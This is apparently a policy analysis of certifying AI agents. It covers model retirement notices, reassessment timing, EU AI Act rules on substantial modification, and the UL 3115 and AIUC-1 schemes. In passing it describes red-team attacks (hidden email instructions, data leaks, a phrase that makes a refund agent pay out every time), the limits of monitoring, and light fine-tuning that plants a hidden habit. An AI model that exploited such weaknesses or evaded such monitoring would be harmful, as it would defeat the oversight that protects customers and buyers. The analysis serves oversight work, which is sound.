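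| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before retirement | 60 days for publicly released models | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews |
| Recent example | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
| Exceptions | Some cloud partners set their own dates | Shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it |

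These promises can change during the life of a certificate. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the 60-day minimum, but an older version of the page gave a general minimum of six months. OpenAI lists only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

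Variant C would be worse off on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the models they are based on, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service system. The retailer couldn't simply repeat its training on the replacement model, and would have to change its agent or its supplier.

### How much of the year a certificate would apply

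Suppose a reassessment takes six weeks, and a retailer adopts each new OpenAI flagship model on the day it comes out. OpenAI's changelog lists the release of GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, followed by GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the last on 3 September 2026. The gaps were 28, 84, 50, 76 and 56 days, an average of 59. The certification body would still be assessing GPT-5.1 when GPT-5.2 replaced it. It would finish assessing GPT-5.2 after 42 days, leaving 42 days of valid certification before the next release. Over all five gaps, the retailer would have a valid certificate for 98 of 294 days, or a third of the time.

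The table repeats this calculation for other reassessment times and other kinds of change, one kind at a time. There don't seem to be any public figures on how often companies edit their system prompts, so the last column uses an assumed rate of one edit every two weeks.

| Length of reassessment | New OpenAI flagship models | Updates to chat-latest | Prompt edits every two weeks (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
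| 2 days | 97% | 95% | 86% |
| 2 weeks | 76% | 64% | 0% |
| 4 weeks | 52% | 32% | 0% |
| 6 weeks | 33% | 14% | 0% |

Anthropic's customers would face a similar pace of model releases. The company released five Opus models between February and September 2026, about 57 days apart, assuming that the earliest retirement date it gives for each model is one year after release.

A retailer that pins its model to one version would do much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the date 29 September 2025 in its name, and Anthropic retired it 427 days later. A retailer that adopted it on the first day and waited six weeks for a certificate would have been covered for 90% of that time. But with only 60 days' notice of retirement, a six-week reassessment of the replacement leaves 18 days to choose it, adjust the prompt and fix anything that fails.

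Pinning the model version doesn't help with prompt edits. If the certificate fixes the whole prompt, the retailer edits it every two weeks, and reassessment takes six weeks, the certificate never covers the prompt in use. Frequent small edits are therefore a bigger threat to the certificate than new models. A plan approved in advance could replace the six-week reassessment with two days of automated tests, which would raise the share of time the certificate covers the prompt in use from zero to 86%.

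The retailer could reach 100% by holding back every change until the new version has passed. This seems the best rule for ordinary changes, and the plan for variant A would work this way. Urgent changes are an exception. If customers discover a phrase that makes the agent pay out every time, the retailer should fix the prompt immediately and accept a suspended certificate, because a certified agent with a known flaw is worse than an uncertified agent without it.

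### What continuous monitoring can and can't detect

The certification body could monitor the agent continuously instead of waiting for the retailer to report changes. Software could compare the agent's settings with the certificate every hour and suspend the certificate automatically if someone raised the refund limit or added a tool. It could also check for upcoming model retirements, since OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form. This would catch most changes the retailer makes, as long as the retailer can't tamper with the monitoring. AIUC sensibly includes changes to monitoring among its triggers.

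Changes in behaviour are harder to detect because someone has to decide whether each refund was right. Suppose staff check 100 random conversations a day. If a change raises the rate of wrong refunds from 0.05% to 5%, they will find about five on the first day. But if the rate only doubles, to 0.1%, they will find about 20 in 200 days instead of 10. An alarm set to go off at 16 wrong refunds would have an 84% chance of detecting the doubling within those 200 days, and a 5% chance of going off if nothing had changed. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release three more flagship models in that time. If a failure depends on a feature found in one conversation in 10,000, staff would wait 100 days on average to check one conversation with that feature.

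Testers can look for changes in a model by repeating the same test messages, but developers are also making this harder. Testers could once set a model's "temperature" to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, but Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. OpenAI doesn't allow custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra either. Nor does it provide log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word and can reveal small changes. Without these, a tester needs many more messages to distinguish a changed model from ordinary variation. Reading the model's written reasoning is no substitute, because AIUC warns that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

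Monitoring records only what has happened. If nobody has yet tricked variant B into emailing an address to a stranger, its logs will show no problem, even though a laboratory might have found the weakness in an afternoon. And when the logs do show a problem, it may be too late to undo. The retailer can't take back an address once it has been emailed, although it can often recover a wrong refund.

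A new method of attack can also make an unchanged agent unsafe. CCDB warns that maintenance offers no assurance against attacks discovered since certification. It provides a separate process, called re-assessment, in which evaluators try new attacks on the same product. If the product fails and its owner keeps the report private, the authority treats the certificate as no longer valid. But re-assessment starts only if someone asks for it, and a certificate holder that suspects its product would fail has little reason to ask. A certification body for AI agents should therefore reserve the right to start a re-assessment itself, and give every certificate an expiry date in case it doesn't use that right.

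## CE marking and general-purpose models under the EU AI Act

Private certification bodies can choose their own rules for handling changes, but EU law sets some of these rules. Under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, companies will have to assess certain AI systems before selling them, put the CE marking on them, and assess them again after a substantial modification. These duties apply to finished systems with particular uses. The general-purpose models inside them fall under separate rules and do not carry the CE marking.

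### Duties for models, a mark for systems

Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

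A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but a provider that fulfils them gets no mark to show buyers.

The CE marking is for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product has to undergo a third-party assessment. Most AI systems fit neither description, and when the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% would face no requirements.

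In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, software that stops an infusion pump from giving a dangerous dose would be a safety component, but software that sorts the pump's maintenance records probably wouldn't.

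The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers explained that harmonised standards, which give companies a recognised way to show compliance, were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A seller that lawfully supplied even one unit before the rules started to apply can keep selling the same type and model. This exemption could be generous for a product like a kettle, whose design may last for years, but it helps the seller of an AI agent less, because the developer of the underlying model may soon retire it, and replacing it could well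 count as a significant change.

### How a job-screening agent gets its CE marking

Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so from December 2027 the company would have to go through these steps:

1. It defines the agent's intended purpose and confirms that the agent is high-risk.
2. It makes the agent meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also sets up a quality management system.
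3. It carries out the conformity assessment, checking the agent against those requirements.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the agent or its documentation, adds its contact details, and registers the agent in an EU database.
5. It monitors the agent after sale, corrects problems, and keeps the technical documentation for ten years.

The company does all this itself, so the CE marking on this agent rests on a declaration, not a certification.

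Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance or infer their emotions, can currently require assessment by a notified body. For AI in regulated products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the existing product law and includes the AI requirements in the same assessment. If that procedure requires a notified body, that body also examines the AI.

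Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the European Union regulation known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), they keep this option only if they also apply harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The delay in writing these standards could therefore send more manufacturers to notified bodies, which may not be ready either.

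To get more assessors in place, the regulation temporarily lets notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess high-risk AI in those products. They must meet certain conditions and apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products take effect. Each designation is limited to particular technologies, which are identified by codes. One code covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies, including agents.

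When a developer builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment, with some exceptions, such as systems provided by the police. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, which the developer pays directly. The job-screening agent doesn't need an assessment by the AI Office or a notified body, even though a mistake could keep someone from getting a job.

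### Intended purpose and the scope of the assessment

The Act's nearest equivalent to a certificate's scope is a system's intended purpose, defined as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including its context and conditions of use. The intended purpose depends on the technical documentation and everything the provider tells customers, including in instructions, advertisements and sales talk. A provider could therefore include conditions similar to those on a certificate, such as a ban on fine-tuning or a list of permitted tools.

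General-purpose systems are difficult to classify because their providers tend to market them for a wide range of uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding recruitment uses in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude them if the sales brochure shows the system ranking CVs.

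This rule is sensible because it stops a provider from promising buyers a wide range of uses and regulators a narrow one. Arconic benefited from a similar mismatch when its certificate covered more panels than its tests did. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect the guidelines to influence how regulators classify systems, as they write in *AI Act Update*.

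### When a customer changes the purpose

Suppose the seller of the refund agent advertises it only for customer service, and a retailer rewrites the system prompt so that the agent ranks job applicants. The weights are the same, but the intended purpose is now high-risk. Under Article 25, the retailer becomes the provider of a new high-risk system. It has to carry out the conformity assessment, sign the declaration and apply the CE marking, even though it didn't train the model or build the agent. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

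The seller stops being the provider of that system but must help the retailer. Under the July regulation, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing where relevant. The seller is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system.

This exception is reasonable when a retailer has ignored a clear warning. But the warning is easy to write, and a cautious lawyer might recommend it to every seller. Retailers that wanted to build a job-screening agent openly and carefully would then struggle to find a supplier willing to help. In theory, sellers who welcome such uses could meet that demand, presumably at a higher price.

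Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and other components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. The July regulation makes breaches of these duties punishable by fines. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not cover suppliers of general-purpose models.

The Act's requirement for written agreements fits awkwardly with its treatment of open-source models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that developers of open-source models without systemic risk need not provide documentation to the companies that build on them. These developers would still need a written agreement with anyone who used their model in a high-risk system, though they may not know who has downloaded it.

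### What counts as a substantial modification

A change to a system that is already high-risk is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the provider doesn't have to repeat tests of anything the change doesn't affect.

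Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to evaluate current employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of the candidates. If the original assessment covered none of this, it is probably a substantial modification. Schnurr then describes four smaller changes that are harder to judge:

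- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the past twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the results for some demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and the cut-off for the shortlist, using the settings page the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

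Each of these changes could affect who gets an interview. Whether a change requires a new assessment depends largely on what the provider documented in the initial one. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation. The definition of "substantial modification" also excludes any other change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment.

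The Act's approach to planned changes resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, except that the seller of a job-screening agent approves its own plan. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. For example, a seller might list "replacement of the model by later versions" as a planned change and never assess the agent again.

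A defender of the Act would reply that mentioning a change isn't enough to exempt it. Schnurr reads the exemption as covering only changes that the provider anticipated and assessed, and whose effects stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but the seller could specify which tests it must pass and which results would rule it out. An authority could later reject a plan that was too vague, but by then the agent might have ranked thousands of applicants.

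### The compute threshold for fine-tuning

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the modified model and take on the documentation duties that come with that role. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

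Few retailers will come near this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters about the same, so to reach the threshold a retailer would need about a third as much data as the developer used. Suppose the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The retailer would then need about 5 trillion. If it has 100,000 customer chats of 1,000 tokens each, it has 100 million tokens, or 1/50,000 of that amount.

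A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations if that model has systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. If the company crosses the threshold, it has to document only the modification, but for a model with systemic risk it must also assess and reduce that risk.

The Commission uses the training threshold to decide who has to document a model, not whether a product built on it is safe. The threshold would be far too high as a test of whether behaviour has changed, because Clarke and colleagues needed far less training to give a model a hidden habit. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". The threshold doesn't conflict with the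 rule on substantial modifications to high-risk systems, because even light fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification under that rule.

The Commission is also lenient about new versions from the original developer. It treats all versions that the developer derives from the same large initial training run as one model, whatever their names. An update that invalidates variant A's certificate might therefore not create a new model under the Act.

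### The three variants under the Act

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent operates in the EU, and later buys a job-screening agent with a CE marking and changes it in similar ways.

| Variant | Refund agent | Job-screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: as first assessed | Not high-risk, so the Act requires no conformity assessment | The seller's assessment and CE marking apply |
| B: more power | Refunds up to $5,000 and email: still not high-risk | Rejects applicants by email without human review: probably a substantial modification, unless planned |
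| C: fine-tuned | Trained on chat logs: still not high-risk | Trained on past hiring decisions: a substantial modification if it affects accuracy or bias and wasn't planned |

The refund agent never needs a conformity assessment under the Act, because Annex III doesn't include refunds. In all three variants, its users must be told they are dealing with an AI system. The retailer can raise the limit to $5,000 and add email without reassessing anything, though data protection, product liability and other laws still apply.

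The same kinds of change have serious consequences for the job-screening agent. Variant B removes the person who reviewed each rejection, and human oversight is one of the requirements the agent must meet. Variant C may learn from managers who preferred one group of applicants to another. If either change is substantial, the retailer becomes the provider and must do its own conformity assessment before using the agent.

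Defenders can point out that the Act puts the burden on uses with higher stakes for people's rights. A wrong refund costs a shop money, so the shop has good reason to prevent it, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn that an agent made a mistake. This approach also fits Wang and colleagues' argument that rules should address the uses of general-purpose models. But a list of uses takes little account of what an agent can do. If variant B emails a customer's address to a stranger, the harm is the same whether the agent's official job was recruitment or refunds.

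### Where it is unclear who must reassess

The Act is clear when one company knowingly makes a substantial modification to one system: whichever company modifies the agent, seller or retailer, must reassess it. A retailer that does so can't shift this responsibility back to the seller by arguing that it merely bought a product.

It is less clear who counts as the provider when the developer of a hosted model changes it without telling anyone. The job-screening agent may start to rank people differently even though neither its seller nor the retailer has changed it. It would be odd to make the model's developer the provider of a recruitment system it has never seen. The seller seems the better candidate because it chose the model and can retest the agent, but it has to know about the change first. Its written agreement with the developer should therefore require advance notice of updates and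 access to the old version while the seller tests the new one.

Combining systems causes another problem. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second bases its alarms partly on the first one's risk scores. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under a plan made in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. But the second system now receives scores unlike those in its tests, and may miss patients who need help. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, so the definition doesn't trigger a new assessment of the combination.

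General assistants can end up being used for high-risk work without anyone deciding to change their purpose. Schnurr considers a company whose human resources staff use a general-purpose system to summarise CVs and compare candidates, but still rank the candidates by hand. It isn't clear whether this makes the company a provider. The Act allows providers to classify some systems that only do preparatory work as not high-risk if they document their reasons, but an authority can disagree. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of AI into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes Schnurr's paper, and such companies may prefer a high threshold, but the concern is reasonable because a small shop can't carry out a conformity assessment every time an employee pastes a CV into a chatbot.

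An agent can go further than an assistant. If a manager tells it to "deal with the vacancy", it might decide on its own to rank the applicants and write to the unsuccessful ones. Schnurr finds Article 25 poorly suited to this case because the purpose emerges from what the agent does, not from anyone's choice to deploy it for recruitment. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps to classify the agent but doesn't settle who its provider is. The company that gave the agent access to the applicants' files was best placed to prevent the problem, and could have done so with a tool restriction that an inspector can check.

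The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical device software. Such lists would be most useful to buyers of AI agents if they covered the changes these buyers are most likely to make: switching to a new model version, adding a tool, rewriting the system prompt and fine-tuning on their data.

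## The first AI certification marks and how far buyers can rely on them

The AI Act doesn't require an assessment of the refund agent, so a retailer that wants an outside assessment has to find a private scheme. Two American schemes issued certificates for AI products in 2026. UL Solutions assesses products against UL 3115, and AIUC assesses agents against AIUC-1. The schemes rely on different evidence, and both cover less than a buyer might assume from the announcements.

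### UL 3115

UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, a set of safety criteria that UL Solutions writes for a technology with no established UL standard. UL Solutions (2025) published it on 31 October 2025 and announced the certification service three days later. Products that meet the criteria may earn the UL Mark. Robert Slone, the company's chief scientist, says in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the company can update an outline quickly and that an outline like UL 3115 may eventually become a full standard.

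The UL 3115 criteria include robustness, transparency, data handling, human oversight and the management of updates. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, they apply to many kinds of product and work alongside existing product safety standards. UL could therefore assess a kettle with an AI feature against both UL 1082 and UL 3115.

UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026. One went to Qcells for an AI agent in its energy management system for data centres. The agent forecasts power generation and demand, coordinates on-site equipment and advises operators. The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which connects a building's sensors and control systems and automates some of the controls. Both products have a fairly definite job, so an assessor can define a good result.

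The announcement said that comprehensive assessments had "confirmed the robustness, reliability, transparency and accountability" of both systems. In a May 2026 interview, Slone said that UL was delivering the service entirely through document review, and that "physical testing is not taking place". Customers send in documents that show how they built their systems. Many readers of the announcement would instead picture engineers feeding the agent false sensor readings to see what it did. Slone also said in the interview that UL tests how a system responds under different conditions. Perhaps he meant that UL reviews the results of its customers' own tests.

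A document review can still find a lot. If the maker of the refund agent applied, UL could read the design of the payment software, check that someone reviews each update, and ask how the maker chose its 6,000 test conversations. But UL would learn of an unfavourable test only if the maker disclosed it, and Arconic failed to disclose unfavourable test results for its cladding. UL could reduce this risk cheaply by choosing a few hundred conversations itself and watching the agent respond.

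Slone says the certificate means that a product met the requirements at one point in time, "for a specific version and use case", and doesn't imply that the technology is free of risk or permanently approved. He stresses surveillance and recertification but gives no interval for either. Omniconn's announcement includes a version number, so a customer offered version 4.1 at least knows to ask whether the certificate covers it. The announcement gives no version for the Qcells agent.

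### AIUC-1

Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents together. Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for the certified company ElevenLabs, that AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, which break down into 130 specific safeguards or procedures, called controls. The requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Which ones apply depends on what the agent can do, so a voice agent has to meet some that a coding agent doesn't.

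Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, describes the steps in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The company first chooses which of its agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help to close them. AIUC then attacks the working system, for example by trying to make it leak data or use a tool without permission. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence. Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the assessment materials.

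The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns each year. This schedule resembles UL's factory inspections much more than a single test before release would, but agents change faster than household appliances. OpenAI's recent flagship models came out about 59 days apart, so a vendor that adopted each one would usually change models once or twice between quarterly tests. AIUC-1 also calls for a policy on approving changes and records of the approvals. An auditor can use those records to check that somebody approved the new model, but not that the agent still behaves well with it.

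About half of AIUC-1's 130 controls are optional. According to AIUC's comparison of AIUC-1 with the Financial Stability Board's proposed practices, the optional controls include human review of high-risk outputs, mechanisms for intervening in what an agent is doing, and documents that divide responsibility between the vendor and its customer. Two vendors can therefore hold the same certificate even if an auditor has checked only one vendor's way of stopping its agent. A buyer who cares about such controls has to ask which ones the audit included.

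The requirements also change. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, the first-quarter 2026 update modified 26 of them, or about half, and added a questionnaire that sets the scope based on the agent's capabilities. Frequent updates help the standard keep up with new attacks, but certificates issued a few months apart may rest on noticeably different requirements.

Certified companies include UiPath, which automates office work (UiPath, *AIUC-1 certification*), and Fieldguide, whose agents help accounting firms with audits (Fieldguide, 2026). BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, joined them in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Each company announced that it was the first of its kind to be certified, but it is easier to be first in a category as narrow as "agentic financial operations platform".

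| | UL 3115 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | One version of a product, for one use | An agentic system that the vendor puts forward |
| Evidence | Documents from the maker | Documents, plus attacks on the working system |
| Who writes the requirements | UL Solutions | AIUC |
| Who assesses | UL Solutions | An auditor accredited by AIUC, and AIUC itself |
| Who issues the certificate | UL Solutions | AIUC |
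| How long it lasts | Describes one point in time, with surveillance and recertification | 12 months, with tests every quarter |

AIUC-1 is clearly the stronger scheme for evidence about an agent. Documents can describe a safeguard against hidden instructions in an email, but sending the agent such an email is a better test of whether the safeguard works.

### ElevenLabs and its three million agents

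ElevenLabs makes AI voices and runs ElevenAgents, a platform that powers more than three million voice agents for customer support, sales, scheduling and other work. When it announced its AIUC-1 certificate and the insurance that came with it, ElevenLabs reported that its agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment".

The announcement doesn't identify the agents that AIUC tested, but the certificate very probably doesn't cover customers' own agents. The announcement describes agents on the platform as "up to 75% of the way towards certification" and invites customers to apply for certificates of their own. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, did so for the agent that answers its callers' questions. According to Limebear, it got the certificate in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set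 up the tests.

ElevenLabs' certificate appears to cover its platform, in whatever configurations AIUC tested, and a customer's agent would have no certificate until the customer gets one. This fits AIUC's statement that the standard applies to "identified agentic systems" and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, which describes AIUC-1 as verifying "a specific AI system or product".

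If the platform meets 75% of the 51 requirements, about 13 are left for the customer. These matter more than their number suggests because they presumably concern what the customer controls, such as the records an agent can read, the tools it can use and the cases it must pass to a person. If the retailer had built its refund agent on a certified platform, the platform's certificate would be equally valid for variants A and B.

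There was only one test for every 514 agents on the platform. If the tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category had about 417. Even if the agents never failed, the usual upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.7% for each category. That bound would apply only to attacks like those AIUC tried, because the tests weren't drawn at random from customers' calls. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures. According to Limebear, certified companies receive a report with a full breakdown of the results, so buyers can ask for it.

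AIUC could instead spread the same number of tests over a random sample of 59 customers' agents, about 99 tests each. The results would be less precise about any one agent, but they would describe the agents that callers talk to.

The insurance seems to cover more than the certificate does. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of agents deployed by customers. An insurer can reasonably cover thousands of agents that nobody has tested individually, because it needs only a rough estimate of their average cost. A hospital that wants to use one of those agents to book appointments needs to know about that particular agent, and would be wrong to infer from the policy that someone had tested it.

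UiPath is more specific in its announcement, naming the three products that evaluators tested (IXP, Agents and Autopilot) and reporting more than 2,000 test scenarios. But UiPath's customers set up their own agents to process payments, handle patient data and make purchasing decisions. The company tells these customers that certification gives them confidence that "AI agents will stay within approved boundaries". Each customer sets its own agents' boundaries, and a test of UiPath's products can't show whether those boundaries are sensible.

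A certificate for a platform is effectively a component certificate, so platforms and finished agents should have different badges, just as UL uses different marks for recognised components and finished products.

### Who chooses and who gets paid

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for many years, raises three objections to the scheme's structure in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He still considers AIUC-1 reports useful evidence.

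The vendor chooses which agent to certify. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what counts as one and which tools and data the assessment includes. AIUC proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary in July 2026, but the proposal doesn't bind vendors. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. That is good practice, but a company that mainly wanted a badge for its website would begin with its least risky agent.

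The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors want to be hired again next year. Zeltser writes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports, which many software companies buy from accountants to document their data security. This pressure may grow as more auditors enter the market. In November 2026 the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that AIUC had fully accredited it, so vendors can now compare it with Schellman. Competition should make audits cheaper, but auditors can also compete by being less thorough.

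Zeltser considers AIUC's overlapping roles the most serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

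Some of this is ordinary, since UL Solutions also wrote UL 3115, assesses products against it, issues the certificates and charges the companies it certifies. One advantage of combining the roles is that vendors can't shop around for a lenient tester, because AIUC runs all the technical tests. They can still shop around for a lenient auditor.

AIUC's help with repairs is harder to defend. Its staff help a company fix gaps, including those in its technical safeguards, and then AIUC tests the result. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids certification bodies to sell consultancy to their clients because people are poor judges of their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the same point about AI companies in general. She writes that if an evaluator helped to design the controls under review, "its objectivity deserves scrutiny." Desai runs Schellman, which says it assesses but never advises. But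 her concern also applies to AIUC, which issues the certificates that her firm's audits support.

AIUC's help makes the agents safer, since a company told only that it had failed might not know what to do. But it would be better if a different firm gave this help, or at least if the AIUC employees who advised a company took no part in testing it.

UL Solutions has a similar issue, because it sells AI advice and training as well as certification. It also offers to verify marketing claims, such as those about data privacy. For medical devices, it says it can't consult for companies when it acts as their notified body. A buyer of a product with the UL AI Mark could ask whether the maker also got advice from UL.

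Certified companies can also influence the requirements. ElevenLabs and UiPath both contribute to AIUC-1, and ElevenLabs helps shape the requirements for voice agents. Manufacturers commonly help write standards because they know how their products fail. But they may favour requirements they already meet, and this risk is greatest where only one or two companies know the subject well.

### Does insurance keep the certifier honest?

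According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC itself would lose money if an agent it certified caused losses. A credit rating agency, by contrast, doesn't have to pay when a bond it rated highly defaults.

The strength of this reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy and that AIUC works with existing insurers instead of building its own distribution. Other companies may therefore pay some or most of the money for claims.

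Suppose AIUC would earn $60,000 a year in fees and insurance income from a doubtful agent that has a 3% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected claim is $30,000, so certifying the agent would be profitable even if AIUC paid the whole claim. AIUC would have a financial reason to refuse only if the chance of a claim were above 6%, or above 60% if other insurers paid 90% of the claim and AIUC's income stayed the same. These numbers are invented, but AIUC could replace them by publishing its share of the losses.

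Insurers make money from bad drivers by charging them more, and they could do the same with bad AI agents. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a reason to measure risk accurately, but not necessarily to set a high standard. A buyer would learn more from the premium than from the certificate, because a very risky agent would have a higher premium than a slightly risky one, but vendors are unlikely to publish their premiums.

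The incentive is also weaker for harm that the policy doesn't cover, and it disappears if the vendor buys no policy. ElevenLabs quotes AIUC's chief executive as saying that insurers offer coverage to companies that earn the certificate, which suggests that a company can have the certificate without buying insurance.

Accurate measurement is still valuable, and insurance claims could improve it. If AIUC insures many agents for several years, it can check whether the agents that did badly in its tests also caused the most claims, and drop tests that don't predict claims. UL 3115 has no obvious equivalent. But AIUC will learn slowly, because with 100 policies and a 3% annual chance of a claim on each, it would see about three claims a year, while the agents, the attacks and the standard all kept changing.

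On balance, the founders' reply answers part of the criticism. Insurance gives AIUC a reason to care about large, insured losses, and a certifier with no stake would lack that reason. But insurance doesn't stop a vendor from submitting its safest agent for certification, or help a customer whose loss the policy doesn't cover.

### How much a badge tells a buyer

How much a buyer learns from a badge depends on how many unsound agents the certifier passes and which agents apply. Suppose half the agents on the market are sound, and the certifier passes 95% of the sound agents that apply. The table shows the share of certified agents that would be sound.

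| | Certifier passes 10% of unsound agents | Certifier passes 40% of unsound agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and unsound agents are equally likely to apply | 90% | 70% |
| Unsound agents are three times as likely to apply | 76% | 44% |

Buyers who insist on a certificate could do worse than buyers who pick an agent at random if the certifier is lenient and the vendors keenest to be certified are those with weak products, who have little else to show. This doesn't seem to be the case with AIUC-1 so far, because established companies such as UiPath and BlackLine have other ways to win trust, and the quarterly tests should put off some of the worst vendors. The risk would grow if large buyers began to require a certificate from every vendor.

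Publishing the share of applicants that fail would help buyers only a little. AIUC helps companies close gaps before it tests them, so nearly all might eventually pass, even if the tests were strict. Buyers would learn more from knowing how many certified agents fail a later quarterly test and what happens to their certificates.

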